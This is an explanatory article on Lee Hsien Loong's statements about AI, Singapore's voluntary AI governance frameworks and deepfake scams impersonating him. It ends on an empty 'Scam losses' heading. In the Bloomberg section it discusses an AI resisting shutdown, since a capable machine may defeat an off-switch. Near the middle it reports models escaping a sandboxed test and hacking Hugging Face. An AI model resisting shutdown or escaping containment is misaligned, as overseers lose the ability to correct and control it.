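# Lee Hsien Loong on artificial intelligence, deepfakes and risks to society

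## Singapore's approach to AI under Lee, 2014 to 2022

Lee Hsien Loong was Prime Minister of Singapore from August 2004 to May 2024 and has since been Senior Minister, a cabinet post for former prime ministers and other senior figures. He has spoken publicly about digital technology for more than a decade, at first mainly as something Singapore had to master. As artificial intelligence (AI) improved, he also spoke about its dangers, including deepfakes, which are AI-made videos or recordings in which a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Much of what his government did about AI came from his ministers and their agencies, whose statements are distinct from his own.

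Lee can program, which is unusual in a head of government. He took a degree in mathematics and then studied computer science on the advice of his father, Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. In *Transcript of Speech by Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong at Founders Forum*, Lee (2015) told a technology industry audience that he was "out of date" because he had written his last program, a Sudoku solver in C++, several years earlier.

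### Smart Nation

On 24 November 2014 Lee launched Smart Nation, a national programme for digital technology in government, business and daily life. In *Smart Nation Launch* (2014), he argued that San Francisco, London, Shanghai and a few other cities were attracting capital and talent and pulling ahead of the countries around them, and that Singapore had to keep up with these rivals. He said one of Singapore's advantages was using information technology everywhere and systematically.

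Lee's case in these early speeches rested on scarce land and an ageing population, though Singapore is also short of workers. He said in 2015 that the island could not keep building roads for ever, and that people aged 65 or over would go from one in nine of the population to one in five by 2030. Many other places had "smart city" schemes by then, but he thought Singapore could add something because it is both a city and a country, with a single level of government. A city could arrange physiotherapy over a video link, but Singapore could also connect that service to its public housing and national healthcare system. He put the new Smart Nation Programme Office inside his own department, under Vivian Balakrishnan, a minister who reported to him.

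Most of the benefits Lee described at the launch were for households. A family going to a lakeside park would use a phone to switch off an air-conditioner they had left on, and ride there in a self-driving car. Sensors in public flats would notice when an old person's routine changed and alert relatives or neighbours. Lee did not mention AI by name, although self-driving cars depend on it.

Lee discussed cyber-security at greater length than any other danger. He warned that malware in a hospital's systems could kill patients and that an attack could bring down the power grid. He also worried about a digital divide between people who could afford and understand the technology and those who could not, and promised staffed centres and affordable training for older people.

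The hospital example proved relevant in July 2018, when investigators confirmed that hackers had stolen the records of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, a public healthcare group. Singapore's Ministry of Health wrote in *SingHealth's IT System Target of Cyberattack* that the attackers "specifically and repeatedly" targeted Lee's personal particulars and the medicines he took. DW's report *Singapore* quotes Lee's guess on Facebook that they wanted "some dark state secret" or at least material that would embarrass him.

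A year later, Lee (2019) gave a longer list of risks in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Smart Nation Summit Week*, naming cybersecurity, privacy and online falsehoods. He immediately added that Singaporeans must not turn against technology or science, since that would "be the end of us". He mentioned AI as one of several experiments, along with autonomous vehicles and blockchain, from which the government meant to learn quickly or "fail fast".

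None of these three speeches presents job losses as a risk. That warning came from Lee's deputy, Heng Swee Keat, who said in *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Singapore FinTech Festival* (Heng, 2019) that automation and connected devices had raised productivity but had also "disrupted the livelihoods of many workers".

### The framework, the strategy and the test

Singapore's main document on the responsible use of AI in this period is the Model AI Governance Framework, issued by the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the data-protection arm of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media. S Iswaran, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019, according to IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019). This first edition was a draft for comment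 and trial use, and PDPC's *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019) gave organisations until 30 June to respond. A second edition followed on 21 January 2020. The two editions get confused, as in Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026), which dates the original to 2020 in its report on a related framework for AI agents that Singapore launched in January 2026.

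PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework, First Edition* (2019) is for organisations that deploy AI at scale, not those that are only updating ordinary software to versions that include AI. Its two principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be "human-centric", meaning that people's well-being and safety come first. It advises companies on internal responsibilities, how much control humans should have over decisions, the handling of data and models, and dealings with customers. The framework is voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it, but companies that follow it must still comply with existing laws.

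PDPC also listed issues the framework did not cover, including legal liability, the effects of AI on employment and the chance of the technology "falling into the hands of the wrong people". It left those to other forums, such as a research centre at the Singapore Management University's law school. The framework therefore dealt with how a well-meaning company should behave and offered nothing against fraudsters.

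Ten months later came the first National AI Strategy, which is a plan for promoting AI more than for restraining it. Heng, who was Deputy Prime Minister and finance minister, launched it on 13 November 2019. The government had committed over S$500 million to AI research and related work, Heng said, and wanted Singapore to be a leader in developing and deploying AI by 2030. MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019), a release from what is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, sets out five national projects:

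- planning freight movements
- running municipal services
- predicting and managing chronic disease
- adapting lessons and tests to each pupil
- clearing travellers at the border

The health project began with SELENA+, a system that detects three major eye conditions from photographs of the retina.

The strategy's demands fall on the government itself. Agencies have to carry out the projects, and a new National AI Office, which opened on 1 October 2019 under the Prime Minister's Office, had to coordinate them. Companies got an invitation and some funding, with no new legal duties. On risk, the strategy relied mainly on the Model Framework and an advisory council on ethics. (A second version, NAIS 2.0, replaced it in December 2023.)

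AI Verify, the last of the three, is a testing kit. IMDA and PDPC developed it, and Josephine Teo, Iswaran's successor as minister, launched it at Davos on 25 May 2022. A company runs the software on its own premises to test its AI system, and gets a report that it can show to customers or business partners. Part of the report comes from technical tests and the rest from "process checks", in which the company states whether it has documents to prove that it followed a given practice. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information stated in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that AI Verify does not define ethical standards, and that a system that has gone through it may still be biased or unsafe. Ten companies had tried the kit or commented on it by then, including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines.

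OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after the toolkit's launch, and public attention moved to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The toolkit could not test such systems, as the AI Verify Foundation acknowledged in its *AI Verify Primer* (2023). It worked on older, simpler models that sort cases into categories or predict a number.

### What a bank would have to do

A model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default is one example. Suppose a bank wants to use such a model and decides to follow the Model Framework.

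A bank using AI to assess loan applications would first decide how much control to leave to people. PDPC describes three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the model only recommends and an officer decides. With a human "out of the loop", the model decides alone. With a human "over the loop", someone can adjust the model's settings while it runs. To choose between them, the bank estimates how likely a wrong decision is and how badly it would hurt the applicant. PDPC ranks a bank loan below a medical diagnosis in its impact on the individual, but leaves the choice of arrangement to the bank. Computer Weekly reported that DBS went through this exercise for its money-laundering detection model and chose human-over-the-loop.

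If past borrowers in the bank's records do not resemble the people now applying, the model may discriminate unintentionally, so the bank should trace where its data came from and test the model on different demographic groups. The bank should also be able to explain refusals. A description of the algorithm would mean little to most applicants, so PDPC suggests telling them what would have changed the decision, for instance "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". If the model is too opaque for that, the bank can at least document that it produces the same result for the same case every time, though PDPC notes that this is not an equal substitute for an explanation.

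When the model alone makes a decision that materially affects an applicant, PDPC considers it reasonable to offer a human review on request. No further review is necessary if an officer has already checked the decision.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a worked example of this case for AI Verify. It is a sample report on a mock credit-risk model belonging to an "ABC Company". The company answered yes to 32 of 85 process checks, no to 29 and "not applicable" to 24, so it had met a little over half of the 61 that applied. The practices it had not fully adopted included keeping adequate logs of the model's decisions and having a mechanism for flagging suspected bias.

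The toolkit also ran three technical tests:

- **Explainability.** The test ranks the factors behind the model's predictions. There were eight, among them income and the size of the loan, but also age, gender and race.
- **Robustness.** The test checks whether the model copes with slightly altered data. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. (On a yes-or-no question, tossing a coin would get 50%.)
- **Fairness.** The test compares the model's error rates between groups, in this case men and women. The gaps were small, between 0.006 and 0.04, where zero would mean no difference.

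The sample report uses mock data, so its figures don't describe any real lender, but it shows how little follows from a poor result. The summary page lists all three tests as "successfully run" because the software finished them, and there is no mark at which the model fails. The report recommends ways to make the model sturdier in response to the large drop in accuracy. The company decides whether the gaps between the sexes are acceptable, and if it thinks they are, the report recommends no further action. The company also chose which characteristic to check, and it picked gender rather than race, although race was one of the factors driving the predictions.

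### The argument over voluntary rules

Teo made the case for the government's approach on the day of the launch, in a *Straits Times* article that Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) republished as *Collaborative, incremental approach is Singapore's way to regulate digital domain* (2022). She said that regulation has to work, and that a government that writes rules without understanding the technology puts itself "in a very difficult position". She preferred to legislate piece by piece, in areas officials already understood well enough, and to update those laws over time. Lee had made a similar point about finance in 2019. According to Information Age's *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong looking to the digital future*, he favoured "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out new products within set limits. He said the government did worry about consumer privacy, but that too much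 wariness would mean nothing happened.

The Future of Privacy Forum, in *AI Verify*, attributes Singapore's light-touch regulation of AI partly to its wish not to deter innovation and investment, and partly to its size. A small country will probably have to follow whatever AI rules the large markets adopt, so it gains little from writing its own early and much more from tools that help companies comply with other countries' rules.

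The learning argument is reasonable, and it explains why there was no pass mark. In 2022 there were no agreed thresholds for a fair or robust model, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA hoped to work some out from companies' results. Teo's supporting examples are weaker. She pointed to Singapore's data-protection law, which gained heavier penalties in 2020, and to its Cybersecurity Act, then due for an update. Both were binding from the start, so they show that Singapore revises its laws but are little evidence of whether voluntary guidance becomes law. The government was also willing to legislate on digital matters. In 2019, while the Model Framework was out for comment, parliament passed POFMA, which lets ministers order corrections to false statements online.

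Some of the best early criticism came from inside Singapore, in the Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019). The group, which included data scientists and academics, supported the framework but worried that competition would discourage companies from following it. Checking data and explaining decisions takes time and money, so a company that suspects its rivals are skipping these steps to reach the market sooner has a reason to skip them too, even if it would rather be careful. The group suggested meetings at which companies could show one another that they were complying, and it wanted PDPC to be able to monitor them, for example by collecting samples of their data and decisions. It also noted that the framework's acknowledgements named only companies and trade bodies, and asked PDPC to seek out academics and civil society.

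PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework, Second Edition*, released in January 2020, added examples and detail but remained voluntary. It says that other rules apply to banks and cites the fairness principles of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, but describes those principles as guidance too. By 2023, the AI Verify toolkit had attracted interest from more than 50 companies, TechNode Global reported. That figure does not show whether any borrower got a fairer decision. An applicant whose bank declines to offer a human review has no claim under the framework and would have to find one in an older law.

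## Lee on advanced AI and regulation, 2023 to May 2024

Lee brought up ChatGPT in parliament on 19 April 2023, less than five months after its release. He joked that it had not written his speech for him yet, though it could probably summarise it quite well. The speech, *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Debate on the Motion of Thanks* (2023), is mainly about how Singapore should cope with a more dangerous world, through national unity, enterprise, a good reputation and a smooth change of leaders. It briefly discusses AI as one of the technologies Singapore's economy had to keep up with. Lee said AI would affect jobs in every sector, including white-collar jobs, enhancing some and eliminating others. He had not presented job losses as a risk in his Smart Nation speeches. In response, he wanted businesses to adapt, workers to retrain and Singapore to bring in skilled foreigners to help.

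Lee did not mention AI at the G20 summit in New Delhi on 10 September 2023, which he attended as India's guest. In *Intervention by PM Lee Hsien Loong in Session III "One Future"* (2023), he asked the G20 to push for reform of the development banks and the World Trade Organisation (WTO), especially its system for settling disputes. His closest remark to the subject of AI was that WTO rules "need to keep pace with digital transformation", which is a point about trade and weak evidence of a position on AI.

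### The Bletchley Park summit

Lee had a position two months later, at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had invited him to the summit, which was about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Lee joined the leaders' session remotely on the second day, while Josephine Teo, his communications minister, attended in person.

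According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the session brought together ten countries, the European Union, and ten AI companies and units, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, before and after release. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

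The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that Lee would speak in the session about Singapore's "practical, risk-based approach" and the need to include many kinds of participant. He set out his views more fully in a social media post afterwards, which the magazine IN Diplomacy reprinted. The post makes three points.

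The first was about ethics. Lee wrote that AI systems need to have "human context and human values" in them, whether a self-driving car is making a decision or a doctor is relying on an AI diagnosis. He welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute and its cooperation with Singapore on testing, and presented Singapore's AI Verify and "evaluation sandboxes" as small steps. They were small because the summit was about the most powerful generative models, which AI Verify could not yet test.

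Lee thought the countries building frontier AI would go on competing but had to cooperate for their own security, since "no one benefits when AI systems go rogue". He expected countries would eventually need some global understanding to stop AI from creating strategic risks and instability. China, one of the main competitors he had in mind, had signed the summit's declaration the day before but was not part of the testing agreement.

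His last point was that the American, Chinese and European "main players" could not settle the rules among themselves, because small countries also use AI and will suffer from its failures. Singapore has done fairly well by this standard. Harjani (2025) reviewed its AI policy and found that it had steadily built its standing as an international player in AI governance. Six days after Lee left office, its leaders also joined the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), a follow-up to the Bletchley session. In November 2024 Teo signed a memorandum on AI safety with Britain, which GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* traces to the two countries' existing cooperation.

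The summit's main document, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), committed Singapore to rather little. In it, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They agreed that these models' abilities were hard to predict, and worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to those risks in their own countries, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. The declaration set no deadlines or penalties and allowed that national approaches might differ, so Singapore could sign it without changing its voluntary rules.

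The testing agreement went further, but its main demand on governments concerned models developed in their own countries, and according to Lee the main developers were outside Singapore. Singapore stood to gain information, because governments planned to share test results, where they could do so safely, with the countries in which a model would be used.

### The Bloomberg dialogue

Lee spoke about AI at greater length on 8 November, six days after the summit, at a Bloomberg New Economy Forum dinner in Singapore. *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum 2023* is a transcript of his conversation there with John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief. Micklethwait noted that Lee had come top in mathematics at Cambridge and asked him whether AI was a bigger change than the internet.

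Lee never said whether it was. He began by saying that most people had no idea where AI was going, and that he did not think the researchers knew either. Although he had studied computer science, he said he had "a vague idea of the principles" but did not understand how developers had got such results out of them. He pointed out that researchers had believed they were close to a breakthrough ever since the 1950s, but that one had not come until ChatGPT. He said that ten times more chips and computing might now be enough to produce a machine that could interview him as well as Micklethwait could. Or the present approach might reach a limit, and progress to insight, judgment and empathy would have to wait for a new idea.

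Lee disagreed with some philosophers who think nobody can ever build a machine that thinks, speaks and acts like a human being, and perhaps appears to feel like one, though he would not guess how long it would take. He expected such a machine to raise very difficult questions. For example, he said that if it is as smart as its makers, they cannot program it in advance to be "stupid enough to be killed". They may think they have installed a special button that makes it obey, he said, but they will not have thought of all the consequences.

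This is a short version of a problem that AI safety researchers take seriously, but it leaves out a step. An intelligent machine would have a reason to resist being switched off only if it had a goal that it could no longer pursue once it was off, though it would not need an instinct for survival. Lee did not explain where such a goal would come from. His other point, that designers cannot foresee everything a system as capable as themselves might do, holds without that explanation. At Bletchley the week before, participants had discussed requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Such a switch may be feasible for a program that balances a power grid, but Lee was doubting that it would be for a machine with human-level intelligence.

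Micklethwait then asked whether America was far ahead of China. Lee thought it was ahead, because of its chips, the foreign talent it attracts (including Chinese and Indian researchers) and its free enterprise system. That brought him back to the AI of 2023, which was no "super cyborg" but an assistant that could help draft a paragraph or a short note. His argument about regulation came out of this comparison, and it is brief:

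1. The people making the breakthroughs work in universities and companies, so they know much more about AI than governments do, including his own.
2. A government that does not understand a technology will regulate it badly. (Lee left this step unspoken, but the argument needs it.)
3. Singapore therefore has to gain experience of operating AI and learn what the pitfalls are, so that it can make "smart decisions to regulate it as we go along".

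He added that some of the people who know most about AI are worried, and that governments had reason to pay attention to them. *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience, understand pitfalls* (Goh, 2023), a *Straits Times* report on the evening, opened with the third step and mentioned the machine that cannot be switched off only near the end.

### What a government can learn from using AI

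The argument works well for ordinary faults. Suppose a government agency has a chatbot that answers 1,000 questions a day. If one answer in a hundred is wrong in the same way, staff will see about ten examples a day and will soon understand the problem better than any official who has only read about it. They will also learn things no document would have told them, such as which answers the public believes without checking.

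At 1,000 answers a day, a fault that occurs once in a million answers will turn up about once in three years. Even after a run with no failures, the usual statistical rule is that the true failure rate could be as high as three divided by the number of uses (with 95% confidence). A whole year without a failure, or 365,000 answers, would only show that the rate is probably below about one in 120,000. That is reassuring for a fault that gives someone the wrong bus timetable, but not for one that causes a blackout.

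Even this calculation assumes that next year will resemble last year. With AI it often won't, because the developer replaces the model with a more capable one or someone starts attacking it. People could use an assistant that drafts short notes for years and learn very little about the human-like machine Lee had described a few minutes earlier. If he was right that its designers could not be sure of stopping it, people might learn their first serious lesson too late to use it.

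Waiting to learn about a technology before regulating it also has risks. The Center for AI Safety (2023), an American nonprofit, described this problem in its newsletter that month as the Collingridge dilemma. Governments need time to understand a new technology before they regulate it, but in the meantime it spreads and becomes harder to control. Lawrence Wong, then Lee's deputy, gave an example in December. He said governments had largely left social media alone, and everyone was now suffering the consequences in cyber-bullying, misinformation and damage to young people's mental health. Governments had not lacked experience of social media, since billions of people had been using it for years.

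Some in Lee's government accepted this limitation openly. According to OpenGov Asia, Janil Puthucheary, a junior minister, told an audience that policy should focus on risks foreseeable from what is happening today and perhaps accept that there will be "unknown unknowns" to deal with "when the time comes". This approach is sensible if unknown problems arrive slowly or do limited damage.

Lee did not claim that using AI would be enough. He also advised listening to worried experts, which is a way to learn about dangers that have not happened yet. The testing he had supported the week before is another. Testers can look for rare failures deliberately, by giving a model thousands of dangerous tasks or chances to misbehave, instead of waiting for a member of the public to run into one. Practical experience still helps, since officials who have run AI systems will be better at judging the test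 results. Ordinary use can also reveal a serious fault through minor versions of it, but only if someone records them and looks for a pattern.

A later incident supports the case for testing, though it also shows that tests can go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down cybersecurity test, got onto the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *Singapore Businesses Face Growing Risks as AI Goes Off Script* (2026) took this as a warning to Singapore, arguing that the country's strategy assumes AI will stay under control. A bank using a customer chatbot would probably not have discovered this behaviour. Singapore's experience of using AI could prepare it to respond to such news, but the country depended on developers and their testers to find the danger.

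### The second strategy

Lee left the details of policy to his ministers. When AI safety came up in parliament on 22 November 2023, Teo referred members to explanations at four earlier sittings that year, as the Leader of the Opposition's record, *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023), shows. It was Wong who launched the second National AI Strategy, NAIS 2.0, on 4 December. (The digital ministry's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) calls him Prime Minister at the time of the launch, but he was still Deputy Prime Minister and finance minister.)

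NAIS 2.0 has two goals, which MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023) calls excellence and empowerment. Excellence means being among the best in a few areas of AI, preferably ones that help with large problems such as public health and climate change. Empowerment means that ordinary people and businesses can use AI with confidence. The government listed 15 actions for the next three to five years, in areas including start-ups, public services and the supply of computing power.

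Singapore's main numerical target was 15,000 AI "practitioners", meaning data scientists, machine-learning scientists and engineers. Wong said this would more than triple the existing pool but did not say by when, as The Straits Times (2023) pointed out. Other aims have no numerical targets. In its official summary, Smart Nation Singapore promises to "significantly increase" high-performance computing and attract the world's top AI creators, and calls for a regulatory environment that is "fit-for-purpose".

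In *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, Wong (2023) made an argument about regulation similar to Lee's a month earlier, but was more specific about the dangers, listing deepfakes, scams, cyber-attacks and misinformation. He said a model might work well 99% of the time and still cause disaster in the remaining 1%. He also predicted machines with human-level cognitive abilities and independent decision-making. But he thought regulators could not keep up with such a general technology, and he opposed strict rules for the time being. Singapore would let companies experiment in regulatory sandboxes, with guard rails to prevent "systemic risks", and would change its rules as the science advanced.

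His example of excessive regulation was a licence that a company could get only by proving that its AI would cause no harm. He said this was very likely to stifle innovation, and it is hard to disagree, since even an ordinary tool such as a kitchen knife could not meet that standard. But a licence could require much less. At Bletchley, some participants had suggested that governments might require proof of safety only for models above a certain level of capability. Such a rule would not affect most companies and would cover the systems that people can learn least about through ordinary use. Wong did not discuss this option in his speech.

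### Guidance for generative AI

Six weeks later Singapore proposed guidance for the kind of AI that its 2019 framework had not anticipated. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation released a draft on 16 January 2024 and took comments until 15 March, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024). Heng Swee Keat launched the final version on 30 May, The Nation's *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI* reported, so it came out two weeks after Lee had stepped down. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine parts:

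- **Accountability:** how model developers, the companies that build on their models and others should divide responsibility.
- **Data:** the quality of training data, and what to do about personal and copyrighted material.
- **Trusted development and deployment:** good safety practice, and telling users what a developer has done.
- **Incident reporting:** ways to report failures and learn from them.
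- **Testing and assurance:** testing by outsiders, to common standards.
- **Security:** protection against attacks that are new with generative AI.
- **Content provenance:** signals that show people where a piece of content came from.
- **Safety and alignment research:** international work on making models follow human intentions and values.
- **AI for the public good:** wider access, training, use in public services and sustainability.

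Several of these parts would provide information that a company can't get from its own use of AI. Incident reporting would let companies learn from one another's rare failures, and outside testing would look for failures before they harm anyone. Content provenance had become more personal for Lee, whose likeness had appeared in a deepfake video the month before the draft came out.

Like its 2019 predecessor, the new framework is voluntary. The *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* calls for a careful balance between protecting users and driving innovation, and says that no single measure will be a "silver bullet". The lack of any obligation weakens incident reporting most, because companies with embarrassing failures have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

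### Lee's last months as Prime Minister

Outside summits and forums, Lee continued to discuss AI mainly in terms of work and competition. In his written *May Day Message 2023*, he named it among the technologies that would disrupt economies around the world, and promised to do everything possible to "buffer those adversely affected". Wong, rather than Lee, gave the speech at that year's May Day Rally, an annual gathering of the trade unions, as *DPM Lawrence Wong at May Day Rally 2023* records.

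Lee gave his 2024 May Day Rally speech two weeks before he handed over to Wong, and called it his last major speech as Prime Minister. *PM Lee Hsien Loong at May Day Rally 2024* contains one sentence on AI. Reviewing twenty years of economic growth, Lee said that Singapore was now "keeping up with dramatic breakthroughs in AI". He later listed technological advances among the world's uncertainties, along with great-power rivalry and climate change, and mentioned that union leaders had told him older workers were worried about keeping up.

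He took up that worry in his farewell interviews, which aired on 10 May. In *PM Lee Hsien Loong's Interview with Local Media* (2024), a journalist asked him about people who lose their jobs at around 50. Lee said cash machines had taken over much of bank tellers' work, but the banks retrained tellers by the hundreds, and some became customer service officers who appear on the screen to help customers frustrated with a machine. "AI has come," he said, and the next smiling face on the screen might be synthetic. He said the real person would then be free to do something else, and the government would work very hard to make sure that he or she could. As evidence he mentioned a S$4,000 training grant for everyone aged 40 or over.

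Lee may have conceded more with this example than he intended. The tellers moved into work that machines could not yet do. By his account, AI now threatened that work too, and he did not say what job would come next.

Lee was blunter about Singapore's position in the Mandarin interview from the same series, *PM Lee Hsien Loong's Interview with Local Media (Mandarin)* (2024). Singapore's port had once been more automated and productive than its foreign rivals, but he said the rivals were now about as efficient, and in some respects ahead in automation and AI. He said Singapore was catching up but would have to run fast.

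## Deepfakes of Lee and Singapore's response, December 2023 to 2026

Scammers were using Lee's name before deepfakes of him appeared in 2023. In April 2022, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Fake News Articles Masquerading As Prime Minister Lee* described online articles in which he appeared to recommend Bitcoin and Ethereum as safe and very profitable. Most were paid advertisements designed to look like news. They linked to a site selling cryptocurrency or other investments, and people who left their contact details there usually got a call from a "representative". Although these articles did not require AI, the deepfakes promoted much the same scam, using video of Lee appearing to recommend the investments.

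### The deepfakes of Lee

On 29 December 2023 Lee warned on Facebook about videos in which he seemed to promote cryptocurrency schemes. In the example in his post, scammers had altered his voice in real footage of a March 2023 interview with CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. According to TODAY's *SM Lee warns of 'malicious' deepfake videos of him* (2024), Lee and the presenter appear to discuss an investment platform supposedly designed by Elon Musk and approved by the Singapore government. The presenter then tells viewers to click on a link to earn "passive income".

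Lee wrote that scammers were turning footage of official events into "very convincing but completely bogus videos". He told people not to respond to videos promising guaranteed returns or giveaways, and to report them through ScamShield, the government's service for checking and reporting suspected scams. Lawrence Wong, his deputy, had issued a similar warning on 11 December. Mothership, a Singapore news site, reported that the fakes of Wong advertised products and also spread a false story that the government was considering bringing back the "circuit breaker", Singapore's Covid lockdown.

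On 2 June 2024, less than three weeks after stepping down as Prime Minister, Lee warned about a fake of his 2023 National Day Message. Scammers had cloned his voice, laid the new audio over the real footage and matched his mouth movements to the words, so that he seemed to ask viewers to sign up for an investment with guaranteed returns. Lee called this "extremely worrying" because viewers might think he had really said the words, The Star reported in *Ex-Singapore PM Lee warns that video of him promoting investment scam* (2024). He advised caution about anything that sounds too good to be true, and told people not to believe any advertisement in which a Singapore office-holder promotes an investment.

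A video like this combines voice cloning and lip-syncing. Voice-cloning software learns from recordings how a person sounds, including pitch, accent and rhythm, and can then speak any script in that voice. Lip-syncing software redraws the area around the mouth in each frame of a real video so that the lips match the new audio. The rest of the picture can stay as it was, so a viewer who checked the fake National Day Message for a strange background or the wrong clothes might well have found nothing wrong.

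Heads of government are easy to deepfake because hours of footage show them speaking clearly, facing the camera in good light. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Detecting and Responding to Deepfake Scams* (2024) suggests that people protect themselves by sharing fewer images and personal details online, which Lee could hardly do.

On 27 June 2024, Lee posted about two TikTok videos that contained no request for money. In them he seemed to comment on relations between the United States and China, tensions in the South China Sea and both powers' dealings with the Philippines. One used his last interview as Prime Minister and had over 190,000 views. The other used a National Day Rally speech and had over 146,000. TODAY said the speech appeared to be from the 2022 rally, while Mothership (2024) said it was from 2019. TikTok said the next day that it had taken action to remove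 the videos. By then the interview video had been up for about a week, judging by the 21 June upload date in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 988*.

Lee accepted that the motive might not be commercial. He thought someone wanted to make it look as if he or the Singapore government supported the views in the deepfakes, which was "dangerous and potentially harmful to our national interests".

Unlike an investment scam, a fake foreign-policy statement can do harm without anyone handing over money, if people in another country take it as Singapore's position. Lee had left the top job but was still in the cabinet, so a remark by him about China could pass for government policy. RSIS's *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (2024), a commentary by two security scholars in Singapore, adds that foreigners unfamiliar with Lee could be misled. The scholars compare the case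 to a fake recording from that May, in which the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, seemed to tell his military to respond to Chinese attacks. That recording was more dangerous because soldiers might have acted on it. Neither Lee nor the two scholars named a government that the TikTok videos had fooled, so the harm he described was only potential.

### Check, report and do not share

Lee's advice in that post went further than before. He told people to check whether a video was real, and said they could find authentic ones on the Prime Minister's Office website, its YouTube channel or official media sites. He also told them to report fakes to the platform and not to share them, "not even to tell people that they are fake", because viewers might not read the accompanying comment (Free Press Journal, *Singapore SM Lee Hsien Loong Again Targeted By Deepfakes*, 2024).

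The advice against sharing is sound, because a warning caption doesn't stop people from watching the fake, and the next person to forward it may drop the caption. The advice is also easy to follow, since anyone can warn their family in words. Lee himself seems to have become more careful. His December 2023 post included an example of the CGTN fake, but in June 2024 he posted only screenshots.

Checking official channels works well for public statements, because Singapore would not announce a change in its China policy only on TikTok. But someone who looks up the National Day Message has to listen to what Lee says, because a quick glance would show the same man in the same setting and could make the fake seem more believable.

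How well reporting works depends on how fast the platform reacts, and a week was long enough for 190,000 views. The Cyber Security Agency also suggests looking for flaws, such as odd facial expressions or sound that does not match the picture, but it says that AI is producing deepfakes "indistinguishable even to the trained eye". If that is right, finding no flaws is weak evidence that a video is real. In 2024, the agency described detection tools for ordinary consumers as still at an early stage.

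### The S$4.9 million video meeting

A fraud that came to light in May 2026 was a much harder test. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), it began when a businessman received a WhatsApp message with the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with Lawrence Wong, by then Prime Minister. An email followed, asking for urgent funding because of the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. It included what looked like a government letter of guarantee, signed by the Prime Minister, promising repayment within 15 business days. The man also signed a non-disclosure agreement.

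He then joined a Zoom call that seemed to include the Prime Minister, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Canada's foreign minister and people from Singapore's central bank and the investment company BlackRock. They discussed the Strait, and a deepfake of Wong gave closing remarks that mentioned the victim's presence. Afterwards the man transferred at least S$4.9 million in several payments.

The police later obtained footage of the call. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists three giveaways: lips that did not match the speech, a distorted background, and sound that came through a single account no matter how many people seemed to be talking. The police concluded that the scammers had laid fake speech over pre-recorded video, as in the earlier fakes of Lee. Asking the Prime Minister an unexpected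 question would probably have exposed a recording, but not software that alters a face and voice live.

Most of Lee's advice would not have protected this man. The scammers appealed to the national interest and promised only to repay him, so the offer was not too good to be true. Victor Keong, a lecturer at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), says in SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister's Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026) that senior executives are used to deciding such matters quickly and that scammers exploit this. Checking the Prime Minister's YouTube channel would not have helped, since nobody would expect to find a confidential meeting there. The non-disclosure agreement gave him a reason not to consult others, and there was no public video to report.

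The victim realised that it was a scam only after he had paid, when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May. On 6 May, the police had put out an alert about similar cases.

The police also offer a simpler rule: Singapore officials never ask anyone by email, phone or video call to transfer money. Following it would have stopped the fraud however good the deepfake was, because people only need to judge the request, not the face. Lee's latest warning was also about direct contact. AsiaOne's *'A call from me? Think again'* (2026) describes a Facebook video from July in which he staged a scam call and impersonated himself.

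### Scam losses

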